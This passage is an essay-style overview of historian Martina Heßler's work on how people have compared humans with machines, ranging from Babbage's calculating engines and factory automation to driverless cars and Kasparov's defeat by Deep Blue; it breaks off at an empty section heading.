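# Martina Heßler on the history of comparing humans with machines

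## Heßler's question and her method

Martina Heßler is a German historian of technology who studies how people have compared themselves with machines since the early nineteenth century. In these comparisons, humans usually seem inferior because they tire, forget, miscount and lose their tempers, while machines supposedly do not. Heßler argues that these traits look like defects only when someone describes humans by standards taken from machines, such as precision, regularity and speed, and that these standards have a history. She calls this way of describing humans the *Figur fehlerhafter Menschen*, the figure of the faulty human.

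Heßler has been professor of the history of technology at the Technical University of Darmstadt since February 2019. A short biography from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Kurzbiografie Prof. Dr. Martina Heßler* (2019), lists two earlier professorships, at the design school in Offenbach from 2006 and at the German armed forces' Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg from 2010. Her article *Die Ersetzung des Menschen?* (2015), "The replacement of the human?", deals with the West German debate about factory automation. She then edited the handbook *Technikanthropologie* (2020) with Kevin Liggieri and wrote the essay *»Faulty constructions«* (2023). Her fullest account is the book *Sisyphos im Maschinenraum* (2025), "Sisyphus in the engine room". The jury of the Deutscher Sachbuchpreis, Germany's non-fiction prize, nominated it in 2025, and Buchkultur's *Shortlist 2026* (2025) lists it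 among five science and technology titles for Austria's Science Book of the Year, but it won neither prize.

### Studying the comparison itself

The book grew out of Heßler's astonishment at the promise that machines would put an end to human error. She collects recent cases. Chris Urmson, the former chief developer of Google's self-driving cars, called humans the last "bug" in the system. The operator of a robot café in New York was delighted that robots need no breaks, never go to the toilet and can work around the clock. The robots' manufacturer added that nobody has to tip them, that they do not steal and that they make better coffee. Much of this is advertising, and some of it may be a joke, but Heßler takes it seriously because people repeat it so casually. These claims were not always obvious, and she wants to know how they became so.

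Audiences at Heßler's lectures have often objected that claims of machine superiority are simply true. A pocket calculator does sums faster and more reliably than a person, and a machine tool works more precisely. Heßler does not try to refute these claims, because judging humans against machines again, whatever the result, would repeat the comparison she wants to examine. She studies acts of differentiation, which are particular occasions on which somebody draws a line between humans and machines. For each one, she asks who draws the line, what argument they use, how they value each side and what purpose the distinction serves.

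Heßler's questions can be applied to the café. The people drawing the line between humans and robots run robots or sell them. They argue by listing things that robots do without. They judge a worker who rests to be worse than one who does not, which follows only if uninterrupted service is the measure of a good barista. Their aim is to justify the purchase. The robot may well make excellent coffee, but they have turned a claim about running costs into a claim about what is wrong with people.

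Heßler defines a "figure" as a movement of thought that describes a relation to reality rather than reality itself. In this case, it is the relation of humans to machines and, above all, to themselves. The figure of the faulty human always has a second half, the supposedly perfect machine.

Something counts as a fault only against a standard of what is right, which somebody has to set. Heßler argues that once people measured themselves against machines, irregularity, slowness, inattention and fatigue became faults, though they had previously troubled nobody or gone unnoticed. Her argument is stronger for slowness, which depends on a set pace, than for mistakes in arithmetic. Wrong sums were wrong long before anyone built a calculating machine, but the machine led people to expect that sums could come out right every time.

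Heßler uses the history of the figure of the faulty human to explain how machines repeatedly came to look like the solution and why people chose them. She does not accept the common explanation that people need machines because humans are limited and make mistakes. She criticises from within, by following the promises, their consequences and the dilemmas they led to, and leaves it to others to list what machines cannot do.

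### A historical anthropology of technology

This method belongs to a wider programme that Heßler calls the historical anthropology of technology. In 2015 she described it as the study of how people at a given time conceived the relation between humans and machines, what place they gave humans in a technical culture, and what images of the human they formed in doing so. The historian does not add her own definition of the human. This separates the programme from the work of the French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan and the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen, who both defined humans as technical beings by nature. Heßler treats their definitions as further historical material, to be dated and placed in context.

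Heßler and Liggieri set out five premises in the introduction to their handbook. Anthropocentrism, the habit of putting humans at the centre, is a historical construct that still has effects. People in each period and culture decide anew what counts as human, machine-like or a mixture of the two. Humans and machines have no fixed essence and exist only in relation to each other. These relations also change, and a walking stick, for example, ties a person to technology quite differently from a body implant. Finally, interfaces help to shape the relations they make possible, so they are not neutral.

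These premises put the two editors at odds with posthumanist theorists such as Karen Barad and Rosi Braidotti, who reject any privileged place for humans in theory. Heßler and Liggieri agree that the sovereign human in full command of technology is an illusion, since people have always lived entangled with their tools. But they think condemning the illusion is not enough, because people have acted on it and engineers have built it into devices designed around "the user". A theory that ignores how people interpret themselves therefore leaves out part of what happened. The editors add that humans have changed the world more than ants or stones have, so a theory that moves them out of the centre plays down their responsibility. This argument concerns the effects humans have had and does not claim that they rank higher. It allows Heßler to study boasts of human superiority and confessions of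 inferiority side by side without endorsing either.

### Sin, error and the deficient being

Complaints about human imperfection are far older than the factory, so Heßler has to show that the figure of the faulty human is more than a new name for an old complaint. She compares it with three earlier ideas, which overlap rather than follow one another in sequence. Christian theology holds that humans are born with original sin, a stain they cannot remove. The idea of humans as creatures who err became prominent in the Enlightenment, when writers worried about unreason; Johann Georg Krünitz's German encyclopaedia described all humans as limited, weak and subject to faults and errors. The idea of the deficient being, the *Mängelwesen*, is closest to Heßler's figure. It holds that nature equipped humans poorly compared with animals and that they make up for this through culture or technology.

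A version of the deficient being already appears in Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*. Epimetheus gives the animals fur, claws and other equipment but forgets the humans, who are left naked, unshod and unarmed until Prometheus brings them fire and wisdom. The eighteenth-century philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder used nearly the same words. He called the human the most orphaned child of nature and derived language from this poverty, arguing that a creature without ready-made instincts is both able and forced to develop. Gehlen, whose main work appeared in 1940, repeated Herder's description almost verbatim but drew the harsher conclusion that such an ill-equipped being needs training and discipline. He also brought in technology, writing that the aeroplane replaces the wings humans never grew and outdoes anything that flies by organic means.

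Heßler finds the same three steps in all of these versions. People compare themselves with an other, whether gods, plants or animals. They find their own bodies weak. Then they point to something that more than makes up for the weakness and lifts humans above every other creature, so the lament turns into praise. Engineers and factory owners of the nineteenth century took similar steps when they compared workers with machines. Heßler calls this similarity a "family resemblance", Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for a web of overlapping likenesses, and does not claim that one idea descends from the other.

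When humans are compared with machines instead of animals, the questions shift from whether they have fur or how they survive among lions to how evenly a body works and how accurately a person calculates or decides. The comparison also covers the mind, unlike the early modern one that goes back to René Descartes, who likened the body to a machine but kept the mind apart. The judgement is harsher too, because calling humans faulty rather than deficient means that they get things wrong and don't merely lack something. Heßler notes that the terms in her sources also include limits, weaknesses and unreliability, and she treats "fault" as the central term in this group.

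The largest difference between the two ideas is the remedy. Herder's humans make up for their weakness with language and reason, which animals do not have. The faulty human's remedy is the machine, which is also the standard humans are measured against. Heßler calls this a strange closed circle because people define the fault as a lack of technical qualities, which only more technology can repair. Gehlen, with his example of the aeroplane, also saw technology as the remedy, but he measured humans against the bird. The circle also makes a good outcome for humans less certain. Output rises, but human labour is removed, and it is no longer clear that humans themselves have advanced.

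Engineers, technicians and entrepreneurs, not philosophers, produced the figure in passing while they tried to make a process run smoothly. Few of them meant to say anything about the human condition, so Heßler calls it a figure of the lifeworld, a term she borrows from the philosopher Hans Blumenberg for what people take for granted. The historian's job is then to make people notice it again.

### Günther Anders, source and witness

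The philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992) described the figure early, in the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The obsolescence of the human"), published in 1956. He coined the term "Promethean shame" for what people feel when faced with the quality of the things they have made. In Anders's account, Prometheus ought to be proud of what he has made, but looking at his flawless apparatus makes him embarrassed by his own body, with its "fleshly clumsiness" and "creaturely imprecision". Anders also used the English phrase "faulty construction" for humans seen this way, and Heßler took the title of her essay from it.

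Anders wrote as a satirist. In one unconfirmed story he told about the Korean War, a computer decides, after "a few seconds of electronic profundity", to end the war, a more humane decision than the one General MacArthur had proposed. Anders told the story to mock the belief that machines decide better than people.

In the book, Heßler calls Anders an indispensable inspiration but says that the historian must also place him in his time. The essay shows why this is necessary: Anders attacked contempt for humans, but he treated their inferiority as a fact. He started from the observation that humans had made things far superior to themselves, and he derived their obsolescence from it. Heßler likewise uses Blumenberg both as a source of concepts and as historical evidence. She borrows his concept of the lifeworld, but she also quotes his remark that the human brain can practically no longer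 catch up with calculating machines as another example of human inferiority being taken for granted.

A historian who learns from Anders what to look for risks finding it everywhere. The best protection is material he did not influence, and Heßler has plenty, since people were complaining about the unreliable human hand more than a century before he wrote.

### Germany and the long view

The book covers the early nineteenth century to the present, with an emphasis on the decades after 1950. Heßler concentrates on Germany and occasionally looks at the English-speaking world. She considers a global perspective important but too much for one book, and suspects that including even other European countries would change the story. She looks for long-term developments and marked breaks, and leaves differences between periods of German history, such as the Empire and National Socialism, to specialist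 articles. Traces of the figure go back to the early modern period, but she is interested in how it came to be taken for granted, not in finding its first occurrence.

Meredith Broussard, a computer scientist and writer, coined the term technochauvinism for the belief that technology is always the better solution, and the critic Evgeny Morozov attacked a similar attitude as "solutionism". Both place it in recent decades and associate it with computers and the internet, Morozov with Silicon Valley in particular. Heßler thinks this leaves out much of the attitude's history, which only a study covering some two hundred years can show. She also compares fields that historians rarely treat together: factory work, calculation and decision-making, driving, companionship and lie detection. If the same simple argument appears in all of them, no single industry can explain it.

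This choice has drawbacks. Heßler calls the figure a basic configuration of Western modernity, but her evidence for so wide a claim is largely German. The journal of the engineers' association VDI and the magazine of the motoring club ADAC are among the essay's main sources. England matters more at the start of the story, because two of the earliest sources, Charles Babbage and Andrew Ure, published there. *»Faulty constructions«* also cites a production engineer writing in 1938 within a few lines of a trade journal from 1974. The continuity is striking, but the long view leaves out what it meant to speak of eliminating human inadequacy in the Germany of 1938.

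## How machine standards turned human traits into faults

### Errors in printed tables

Before electronic computers, astronomers, navigators, surveyors and insurers looked up numbers in printed tables. People called "computers" calculated these tables by hand, and others copied, typeset and proofread them. In 1821 the English mathematician Charles Babbage and his friend John Herschel were checking astronomical tables that two computers had worked out separately. The results did not match, and Babbage exclaimed, "I wish to god these calculations had been executed by steam." The historian Doron Swade notes in *Automatic Computation* that Babbage told this story at least three times and gave himself a larger part each time.

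Babbage then designed the difference engine, which reduces calculation to repeated addition. He tested a first model on the formula x² + x + 41. For x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the values are 41, 43, 47 and 53. They rise by 2, 4 and 6, and these steps rise by 2 each time. A machine that starts with 41, a first step of 2 and a constant increase of 2 can therefore produce the whole table by adding. The next step is 8, so the next value is 61.

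In 1822 Babbage argued for a larger engine in an open letter to the president of the Royal Society, *Babbage's Letter to Sir Humphry Davy*. A friend had corrected more than five hundred errors in a copy of the French tables of the sun and moon, and Babbage found another as he leafed through it. He blamed careless proof correction. A friend who wrote down the model's results kept ahead of it at first, but once the numbers reached four digits the machine was at least as fast. In one trial it produced 44 digits a minute. A falling weight could keep it going at that rate for any length of time, and Babbage doubted that many writers could copy so fast for hours. His friend had made no mistake, but he would have tired, and the comparison with the machine made that a fault.

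Twelve years later, in *The Calculating Engine* (1834), an article in the *Edinburgh Review*, the science writer Dionysius Lardner based his case for the engine on human error. He picked forty tables at random and found that their publishers had themselves listed corrections for over 3,700 errors. One list of more than 1,100 errors contained further errors. Lardner's remedy was the "unerring certainty of mechanical agency". Heßler quotes more of this praise, including his description of the engine as tireless and infallible, in her essay in *Faktor Mensch*, the yearbook of Alpsancar, Friedrich and colleagues (2023). She finds something close to obsession, and even rage, in the way these men counted human errors.

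In Lardner's own examples, loose type and unchecked copying caused some of the errors in printed tables, so human carelessness was only one possible description of the problem. In one case, the inking balls pulled two loose pieces of type out of a page of logarithms, and the pressmen put them back in the wrong order. At least sixteen later sets of tables repeated the error because their makers had copied from the first. Most of the five hundred errors in Babbage's French tables also seem to have arisen in printing.

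The infallible machine did not exist. Work on the engine had collapsed in 1833, with about a seventh of its calculating section assembled. Babbage was more cautious than Lardner. He admitted that his first model suffered from bad workmanship, and he built in a device to correct small errors before they could add up. He also devised a check that could find a misplaced piece of type among thirty thousand others within half an hour. In a later design, the engine jams when a wheel slips too far, so that it calculates correctly or not at all. Swade concludes that Babbage believed safeguards could make machines infallible, though they were not so by nature.

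Swade also explains why Lardner wrote so much about errors. His article grew out of a lecture tour of England's northern industrial cities, where his hosts thought the mathematics too hard for their audiences, so Lardner played it down and dramatized the scandal of the faulty tables. Babbage cared more about the new mathematics the engine might make possible, which was the subject of four of the five papers he wrote about the engine in 1822. Experts in England, Sweden and France later rejected the engine as a way of making tables. This evidence weakens Heßler's portrait of Babbage as a man driven by anger at human error, but it supports her view that complaints about faulty humans helped to justify machines, since Babbage himself stressed errors most in the letter he wrote to win support.

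Babbage's plans for saving labour complicate Heßler's account in another way, because part of the standard she traces to machines came from the division of labour. His example was a set of tables that the French government had commissioned from the engineer Gaspard de Prony. A few eminent mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight skilled calculators turned them into numbers, and sixty to eighty people did the remaining additions and subtractions. Babbage reckoned that the engine could cut the staff from 96 to 12. Lardner remarked in a footnote that the human computers who made the fewest errors were those who understood nothing beyond addition. De Prony had organised human work as a series of mechanical steps, in which further knowledge of mathematics was no help, before any machine could carry them out.

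### From the factory to the laboratory

Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who wrote about the textile industry, judged factory workers in a similar way. In *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), he wrote that the most perfect manufacture does without manual labour entirely. In a passage reprinted in the Modern History Sourcebook, he complained that the more skilful a workman was, the more "self-willed and intractable" he tended to be. Ure considered such a man a poor component of a mechanical system, because his "occasional irregularities" could damage the whole. He wanted manufacturers to reduce the work to vigilance and dexterity, which the young could learn quickly.

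Ure treated imprecise work, such as unevenly spun thread, and workers' insistence on their own methods as the same kind of fault, though the second was a challenge to the owner's authority. In a workshop, that independence could be part of a craftsman's skill. By calling it an "infirmity of human nature", Ure presented a conflict over who controls the work as a defect of the worker.

Heßler's essay explains the change by comparing factories with craft production. Irregularity was not a fault in handmade goods, and it could even distinguish a good piece. A factory depends on an even pace and uniform parts, so a worker whose pace or output varies disrupts everyone else, and evenness becomes a requirement of the job. The decisive step comes when people stop saying that the job requires a steadier pace than people can keep and start saying that people are irregular. They then blame the human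 body, with its fatigue, poor memory and wandering attention, and nobody asks whether the job requires too much.

Heßler finds a parallel in the work of the historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison. They describe how "mechanical objectivity", the ideal of keeping the observer's subjectivity out of scientific results, became dominant in the natural sciences around the middle of the nineteenth century. Galison relates this to wider changes of the period and quotes Ure to show that factory owners, too, wanted to banish the human hand. The parallel suggests that factory owners were not only trying to save on wages. But manufacturers worried that a worker would not do the same thing twice, while scientists worried that an observer would read too much into what he saw, a bias that even a perfectly regular observer can have.

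### The same complaint until 2015

Engineers repeated Ure's argument long after his machines had become obsolete. In 1938 the German production engineer Carl Dolezalek wrote that taking people out of mass production also removed their errors and inadequacies, which often caused "unpleasant surprises". In 1946 the Canadians Eric Leaver and John Brown described an automatic factory in *Fortune* magazine under the title "Machines Without Men". The machines they described would see, hear and feel better than humans, need no sleep, have no good and bad hours, and not strike or protest. In the 1950s the automation specialist John Diebold called humans inadequately constructed.

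In 1974 Vladimir Hubka published a list of human failings in the journal of the German engineers' association VDI. The list appeared under the subheading "Inadequacies" and included laziness and mental sluggishness. In 2015 engineers assured the journal's readers that human error would no longer be possible in a "smart factory", where networked machines coordinate production.

The wording changed little, but the complaints differed. Dolezalek wrote about the quality of goods. Leaver and Brown also objected to disobedience such as strikes, which are a fault only from the employer's point of view. Heßler observes that human faults appeared far less often in the VDI's journal after the early 1980s, by which time engineers were preoccupied with faulty technology. The promise of 2015 revived an old argument after this quieter period.

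### Decisions, driving and lies

After the Second World War, the argument spread from calculation to decisions. American researchers, among them Herbert Simon, Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling, developed a rule-bound form of reasoning for a world under nuclear threat, which the historian Paul Erickson and his colleagues call "Cold War rationality". Its advocates feared that emotional and inconsistent people would make catastrophic decisions, and some concluded that computers might decide better. Consistency replaced correctness as the standard, because a decision about war, unlike a sum, has no single right answer against which anyone can check the person or the machine.

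Complaints about drivers multiplied when ordinary Germans began to buy cars in the second half of the twentieth century. Writers in the magazine of the motoring club ADAC worried about weak eyes, tiredness, poor circulation and slow reactions. In 1957 the club's vice-president promised that automated driving would be precise and error-free. Five years later, a doctor lamented in the magazine that human inadequacy limited the car, which he considered the century's most brilliant means of transport. Driving illustrates Heßler's argument better than arithmetic does, because people's reactions were as fast as before, but they now had to react at speeds no pedestrian reaches.

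The lie detector fits this pattern less well. Lying was a vice long before anyone built a detector, so machine standards cannot have made it a fault. Heßler includes the detector among the "moral machines", which people built to supervise each other's conduct. It was new in that it used a machine to check honesty. The detector also leaves the human in place, whereas the automatic factory was meant to do without workers.

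Heßler's London lecture, *Flawed Humans, or What Makes Technology Better than Humans* (2022), adds love to the list. In the book she quotes a recent promise that AI friends are always there for you and never in a bad mood. Bad moods are an ordinary part of friendship and become a defect only when someone compares a friend with a product that has none.

Chris Urmson's remark about the last "bug" also treated the driver as a faulty part of the car, since a bug is a mistake in a program. The roboticist Ronald Arkin went further and argued that autonomous drones would kill more humanely than soldiers because they feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge and follow clearly defined rules. He is right that frightened and vengeful soldiers commit crimes, but he treats humane conduct as a matter of following rules. People still have to write those rules, and if the rules are inhumane, a drone that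 follows them perfectly will be inhumane too.

### What "better" means

In an interview with Armin Scharf, *Design Shows That Machines Aren't Flawless*, Heßler named the values behind the claim that machines are better: efficiency, productivity, precision and speed. She asked whether every situation needs them, or whether people should sometimes put other values first. Her central claim is that "better" always means better by some measure, and that people have to choose the measure.

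A standard can be chosen without being arbitrary. An error in a navigator's table may lose the ship, so sailors have little choice but to value precision. A café owner has more freedom and can value quick service or a chat at the counter. It also matters who chooses the standard. Ure's mill workers did not decide that their work should be judged by its evenness, and striking was one of the few ways they could dispute the pace.

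Heßler calls the attitude behind such comparisons technochauvinism, a term she takes from Meredith Broussard, and distinguishes it from two related ideas. The American physicist Alvin Weinberg coined "technological fix" in the mid-1960s as a term of praise. He believed that engineers could solve social problems quickly and cheaply while social scientists were still looking for causes. He even suggested that air conditioners and televisions in poor districts would prevent what people then called race riots. Evgeny Morozov's "solutionism" was a criticism from the start. He objected to recasting complex situations as problems with computable solutions, and he argued that many of these were not problems at all. He thought inefficiency and ambiguity were often virtues mistaken for faults.

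"Technological fix" and "technochauvinism" both describe how people deal with a problem. Technochauvinism also describes how they regard each other, since Broussard's technochauvinists consider computers superior to people. Heßler emphasizes the word "chauvinism" because those who exalt the machine also belittle humans, including themselves. Weinberg's air conditioners would count as a technological fix even if he had thought highly of the residents. Leaver and Brown, however, were also disparaging workers when they praised machines for never sleeping or striking.

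This emphasis explains why Heßler dates the attitude so early. Historians have found that by the end of the nineteenth century many people trusted technology to solve social and political problems. Heßler looks instead for contempt in the comparison of humans with machines, and she finds it about two hundred years ago, in Ure and the circle around Babbage. The evidence supports this date for the contempt, but it is thinner for the sweeping belief that Broussard describes. Lardner wanted a machine to calculate tables and Ure wanted machines for mills, and neither proposed handing friendship or warfare over to machines. Technochauvinism in Broussard's full sense took shape only as people extended the argument from one field to the next, mostly after 1945.

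### If the machines really are better

This history does not refute the objection from Heßler's audiences that machines really are better. A calculator's speed and reliability can be measured, and they do not depend on Lardner's lectures.

Heßler told Scharf it is fine that a calculator calculates better than we do. But she argues that machines' better performance does not make humans deficient, because fatigue is a fault only by the machine's standard. She disputes how widely that standard should apply. For example, she thinks people should discuss much more thoroughly whether care homes need robots. A robot may lift residents without tiring, but the residents may care more about who is lifting them.

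The reply is strong where people disagree about the measure, as they do about care, but weaker where nearly everyone agrees, so driving is a harder test for it than the care home. Supporters of driverless cars promise fewer deaths. Safety is not among the four values Heßler named to Scharf, and people wanted to stay alive long before they compared themselves with machines. If driverless cars injure fewer people per kilometre than human drivers do, they are better by a standard that did not come from machines.

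A fair comparison of driverless cars with human drivers has to cover the same kinds of roads, the same weather and injuries of the same severity. It also has to specify which human drivers are included, because the average for all drivers includes the drunk and the exhausted, and a sober driver in a modern car with automatic emergency braking is safer than that average. But if the driverless car were much safer than that sober driver too, the history of the standard would be no argument against using it.

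Even that result would not prove Urmson right about the bug. Crashes depend on the speed, the road and the vehicle as well as the driver. Since the 1960s, critics have rejected the simple idea that humans are the main cause of accidents. In the early decades of mass motoring, the usual responses to crashes were traffic rules, penalties and safer vehicle design. Lower speed limits or more trains would also save lives. Crash rates can show which driver is safer in a fast car, but people still have to decide how fast cars should go and how many deaths they will accept to save time.

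## How people argued that humans are unique

Many people who disliked being measured against machines responded by naming an ability that they said no machine could share. Heßler calls this the claim to a special position of humans, a *Sonderstellung*. The claim is about as old as the figure of the faulty human. Her book mentions early nineteenth-century sceptics who doubted that the new calculating machines could work without human care and a "wise" judgement of their results. The ability people named changed as machines improved.

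### From the mind to the electronic brain

In a chapter of Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić's *Autonome Systeme und Arbeit* (2019), a volume on AI in the workplace, Heßler notes that René Descartes believed only humans have minds and regarded animals, like the human body, as automata. In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes gave two ways to tell a human from a machine built to look like one. First, the machine might utter words, but it could not arrange them to answer whatever people said to it. Second, it might do some things better than any human, but it would fail at others, because it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from understanding.

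This division let people concede that a loom or a steam engine could outdo the human arm and still consider humans special because of their minds.

In the 1950s the computer put this arrangement in doubt. Germans often called it the "electronic brain", especially when they discussed whether it could replace the human one. In Detroit's car plants, automation had meant linking machine tools and moving workpieces between them without human hands. Heßler explains in *Herausforderungen der Automatisierung* (2015) that the attempt to transfer control as well was new after the war. In a numerically controlled machine tool, for example, a stored program guides the tool in place of the worker's hand. A writer in a West German trade union journal observed in 1956 that mechanisation had replaced humans only as work animals, while automation replaced their mental power, in which they had believed themselves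 irreplaceable.

Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, made this replacement conceivable. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off. A worker who reads a gauge and adjusts a valve does much the same, if one describes the work purely as handling information. The cyberneticist Abraham Moles concluded that it did not matter whether the parts of such a system were people or devices. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded the field, predicted that the new industrial revolution would devalue the human brain, at least in its simpler and more routine functions, as the first had devalued the arm. Hans Luther, a former German chancellor, feared that if human heads shrank, humans might die out like the dinosaurs, which had enormous bodies and tiny heads.

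### The West German debate on automation

In her 2015 study of the automated factory, Heßler asks how different groups in West Germany described the relation between humans and machines in the 1950s and 1960s. Her main source is the *VDI-Zeitschrift*, the journal of the engineers' association. She also uses *Der Spiegel*, *Die Zeit*, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, the unions' monthly journal, union and church conference papers, and widely cited books, including those by Wiener and John Diebold. Few West German factories had automated much by then, and contemporaries complained that the debate lacked facts, so these sources are better evidence of people's hopes and fears than of what happened on the shop floor.

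Engineers mostly discussed what distinguishes humans from machines, while unions cared more about wages, retraining and working hours. Unions warned that automation would endanger jobs and devalue labour, but neither group rejected automation itself.

At first, engineers wrote freely about replacing people. In 1956 a contributor to the *VDI-Zeitschrift* described the ideal factory as a plant that starts at the push of a button and runs without human involvement until somebody pushes another. Soon contributors were insisting that the worker would become the controller and master of the machines. Heßler concludes that engineers could no longer say openly that machines would replace even the human controllers. A change in the Brockhaus encyclopaedia fits this reading. Its first entry on automation, in 1967, gave the limits of human performance as a main reason for automating, and the next edition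 dropped that statement.

Heßler's own examples suggest the change was less clear-cut than this. The psychologist O. Kroh wrote in the journal in 1954 that one could regard humans as replaceable in principle, but in the same article he called on readers to become aware of humans' special position. The push-button factory and one of the clearest promises of mastery appeared in the same year. Engineers seem to have held both ideas for a time, then kept the one that frightened people less.

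### Masters, workers and idlers

The promise of mastery reversed Karl Marx's complaint that the factory made the worker an appendage of the machine. Anton Steeger, a regular contributor to the *VDI-Zeitschrift*, conceded in 1956 that humans had sometimes looked like slaves of the machine, but he expected automation to make them its masters again. Siegfried Balke, the federal minister for atomic affairs, thought that being master of a fully automatic plant would give real satisfaction. According to the journal, electronics had given humans a tireless slave. Heßler points out that engineers used the image of master and servant as a plain hierarchy and ignored G. W. F. Hegel's more complicated version, in which the master comes to depend on the servant's work. That dependence would have complicated the argument that humans were still in charge.

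Engineers also promised that automation would free workers from toil. Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" had prescribed the one best way to perform each step of a job, and workers followed written instructions. Automation would give this routine work to machines and leave people the work that needed intelligence. Diebold expected workers to feel a new craftsman's pride, and some engineers imagined them in dinner jackets. Union authors sometimes agreed, and one wrote in 1953 that the "worker-engineer" would replace the dull factory drudge.

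The engineers' general promise went well beyond the evidence. Reports from automated workplaces described operators who had nothing to do for long stretches but could not relax, because a fault might require them to step in at any moment. *Der Spiegel* described workers who felt guilty about their idleness, and some plants let them play table tennis or keep fish. The union expert Günter Friedrichs granted in 1968 that automation might free people for creative work in the very long run, but he recalled John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. He expected some workers to rise and others to fall. The French sociologist Georges Friedmann had already said in 1960 that the available studies showed no clear trend, and that automation sometimes lowered the skill a job required.

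Many workers saw the loss of toil as a problem in itself. Marx and Friedrich Engels had taught that work chiefly distinguishes humans from animals, and wages, status and social insurance all depended on having a job. *Der Spiegel* reported that men at the steel company Klöckner wanted to go home in a sweat-soaked shirt, not press buttons. Günther Anders summed up their attitude by adapting Descartes: "I sweat, therefore I am." In 1958 the philosopher Hannah Arendt warned of a society of workers who were running out of work, the only activity they still understood. Others welcomed the free time. A speaker at a VDI conference in 1953 revived the ancient view that true humanity lies in leisure. A union author doubted that people would know what to do with their free time and thought the unions should educate them.

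These writers disagreed about machines partly because they disagreed about what makes people human. Whether a worker gains or loses by exchanging a lever for a control panel depends on whether the mind or physical work sets people apart. Factory studies could show how skilled or how boring the new jobs were, but they could not settle that question.

Heßler attributes the engineers' insistence on human mastery to the war. After mechanised warfare, industrial killing and the atomic bomb, many Germans regarded technology as a demon that had escaped human control. Engineers complained that they were being put on trial. They defended both their profession and automation by presenting the automated factory as a place where humans ruled over machines. The debate also took place during the post-war boom, when it was easier to argue about human dignity because few people were losing their jobs. Wages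 were rising, working hours were falling, and West Germany reached full employment in 1961. The union leader Ludwig Rosenberg warned in 1963 that full employment was temporarily hiding the effects of automation.

The war explains well why engineers wrote about the special position of humans more than other groups did. They may still have been sincere, since people can believe an argument they use in their own defence. Balke, at least, saw a ritual in it, remarking that speakers on festive occasions always made a "rhetorical bow" to the mind and assured everyone that humans were at the centre. Heßler says that her study cannot show what the workers thought. Those who kept their jobs were apparently less unhappy than the press and the unions claimed, but she doubts that they felt like masters. She adds that nobody has yet written the history of those who lost their jobs.

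### Whatever machines cannot yet do

Engineers assured readers that machines would take over only the routine part of mental work, but people tend to call a task routine once a machine can do it. Heßler takes a name for the underlying idea from Jan Müggenburg and Claus Pias, who studied the American debate of the 1960s about computers and automation. One side in that debate defined the human by remainder, as whatever is left once machines have taken over everything that can be mechanised. Other researchers were meanwhile trying to build self-organising machines that behaved unpredictably, like living things, and saw no need for a sharp line between the two.

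Descartes named a particular ability and explained why machines would lack it. If humans are instead defined by whatever machines cannot do, the definition depends on what engineers build. Each new machine then changes what it means to be human, although humans have not changed, and the set of uniquely human abilities can only shrink.

In the 1970s and 1980s, the American philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum set out the limits of computers. Heßler groups them together, but technical progress weakens some of their arguments more than others. GameLabWiki's *Deep blue*, a university summary of Heßler's work on chess, reports that Dreyfus, the author of *What Computers Can't Do*, held that computers could not understand what people merely imply, tell the important from the unimportant or cope with the complexity of everyday life. These are claims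 about performance, so a better machine can prove them wrong. Today's language models already make the claim about implied meaning hard to defend.

Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book for handling Chinese characters. By following the rules, this person answers questions in Chinese perfectly without understanding a word. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only follows rules for handling symbols, does not understand either. Critics reply that the understanding may belong to the whole system of person, room and rule book. Better answers from machines would not settle this dispute, because Searle's argument already assumes perfect answers.

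People who defend human uniqueness today often appeal to creativity and "true emotions". Both terms can refer to what someone can do or to what they experience. If creativity means producing something new and good, people can test machines for it, and the claim that only humans have it may turn out to be false. If it means that the maker experiences something while making the work, the quality of the work can't prove or disprove it.

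### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Chess let people see the number of uniquely human abilities shrink. Early AI researchers chose it as a test because they considered it a sign of human intelligence. In February 1996, the world champion Garry Kasparov lost a game to IBM's computer Deep Blue but won the match 4–2. Before the 1997 rematch, he said he would defend the "honor of humanity", but he lost 3.5–2.5, as Borchers recounts in *Checkmate in 37 moves*.

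After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the press wrote of a monster and of humiliation. According to Heßler's chapter on computer chess in West Germany, *"If you can't beat 'em, join 'em"* (2018), the audience booed the IBM developers and applauded Kasparov warmly. One developer recalled that IBM's management had forbidden the team to look too pleased. Hardly anyone argued that Deep Blue was a human achievement, the product of decades of research.

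Chess players then played down what the machine had done. Deep Blue used "brute force", calculating enormous numbers of possible moves without first separating sensible moves from senseless ones, and evaluating the positions they led to. Many players called this stupid and said that the computer could not really play chess, whereas humans had creativity and intuition. Chess in turn lost some of its standing as a sign of intelligence. *The Triumph of "Stupidity"* (2017) is about this reaction, which Heßler calls the "AI effect", meaning that people stop counting an ability as intelligent once a machine has it.

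Researchers had chosen chess as a test because they assumed that only an intelligent being could play it well. Deep Blue played it superbly but could do nothing else, as Descartes had expected of a machine, so it was reasonable to conclude that chess had been a poor test. Rejecting a test becomes evasive only when someone names a new one after every defeat and never says what result would change their mind.

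The claim that creativity makes humans unique was also hard to defend. Chess magazines printed letters from players whose computers had found moves the players would never have thought of, including some that looked like mistakes until they won the game.

Chess players also tried to keep computers out. In 2000 a sponsor offered to support the Dutch championship if a computer took part. Players asked what nationality it had, how it had qualified and who would get the prize money. Some objected that nobody could have a beer with it afterwards, and that gorillas do not enter wrestling championships. That same year a computer won the German blitz championship, after which the organisers admitted only members of the German chess federation. The international federation banned programs from all rated events.

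In 1997, shortly before his rematch with Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed that humans and computers play as partners. He and Veselin Topalov each used a computer in the first such tournament, in León in 1998, and drew, although Kasparov had easily beaten Topalov the year before when they played without computers. Supporters of the idea described the human in such a team as the "boss" who makes the decisions. But one player admitted that after thinking briefly he could hardly resist asking the computer, and another noticed that his tactical skill had declined. Kasparov later complained that young players treated the computer as an oracle and could not explain the moves it recommended. In Heßler's view, the talk of human leadership reassured the players, but in practice they had come to depend on their machines.

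### What the defenders get right

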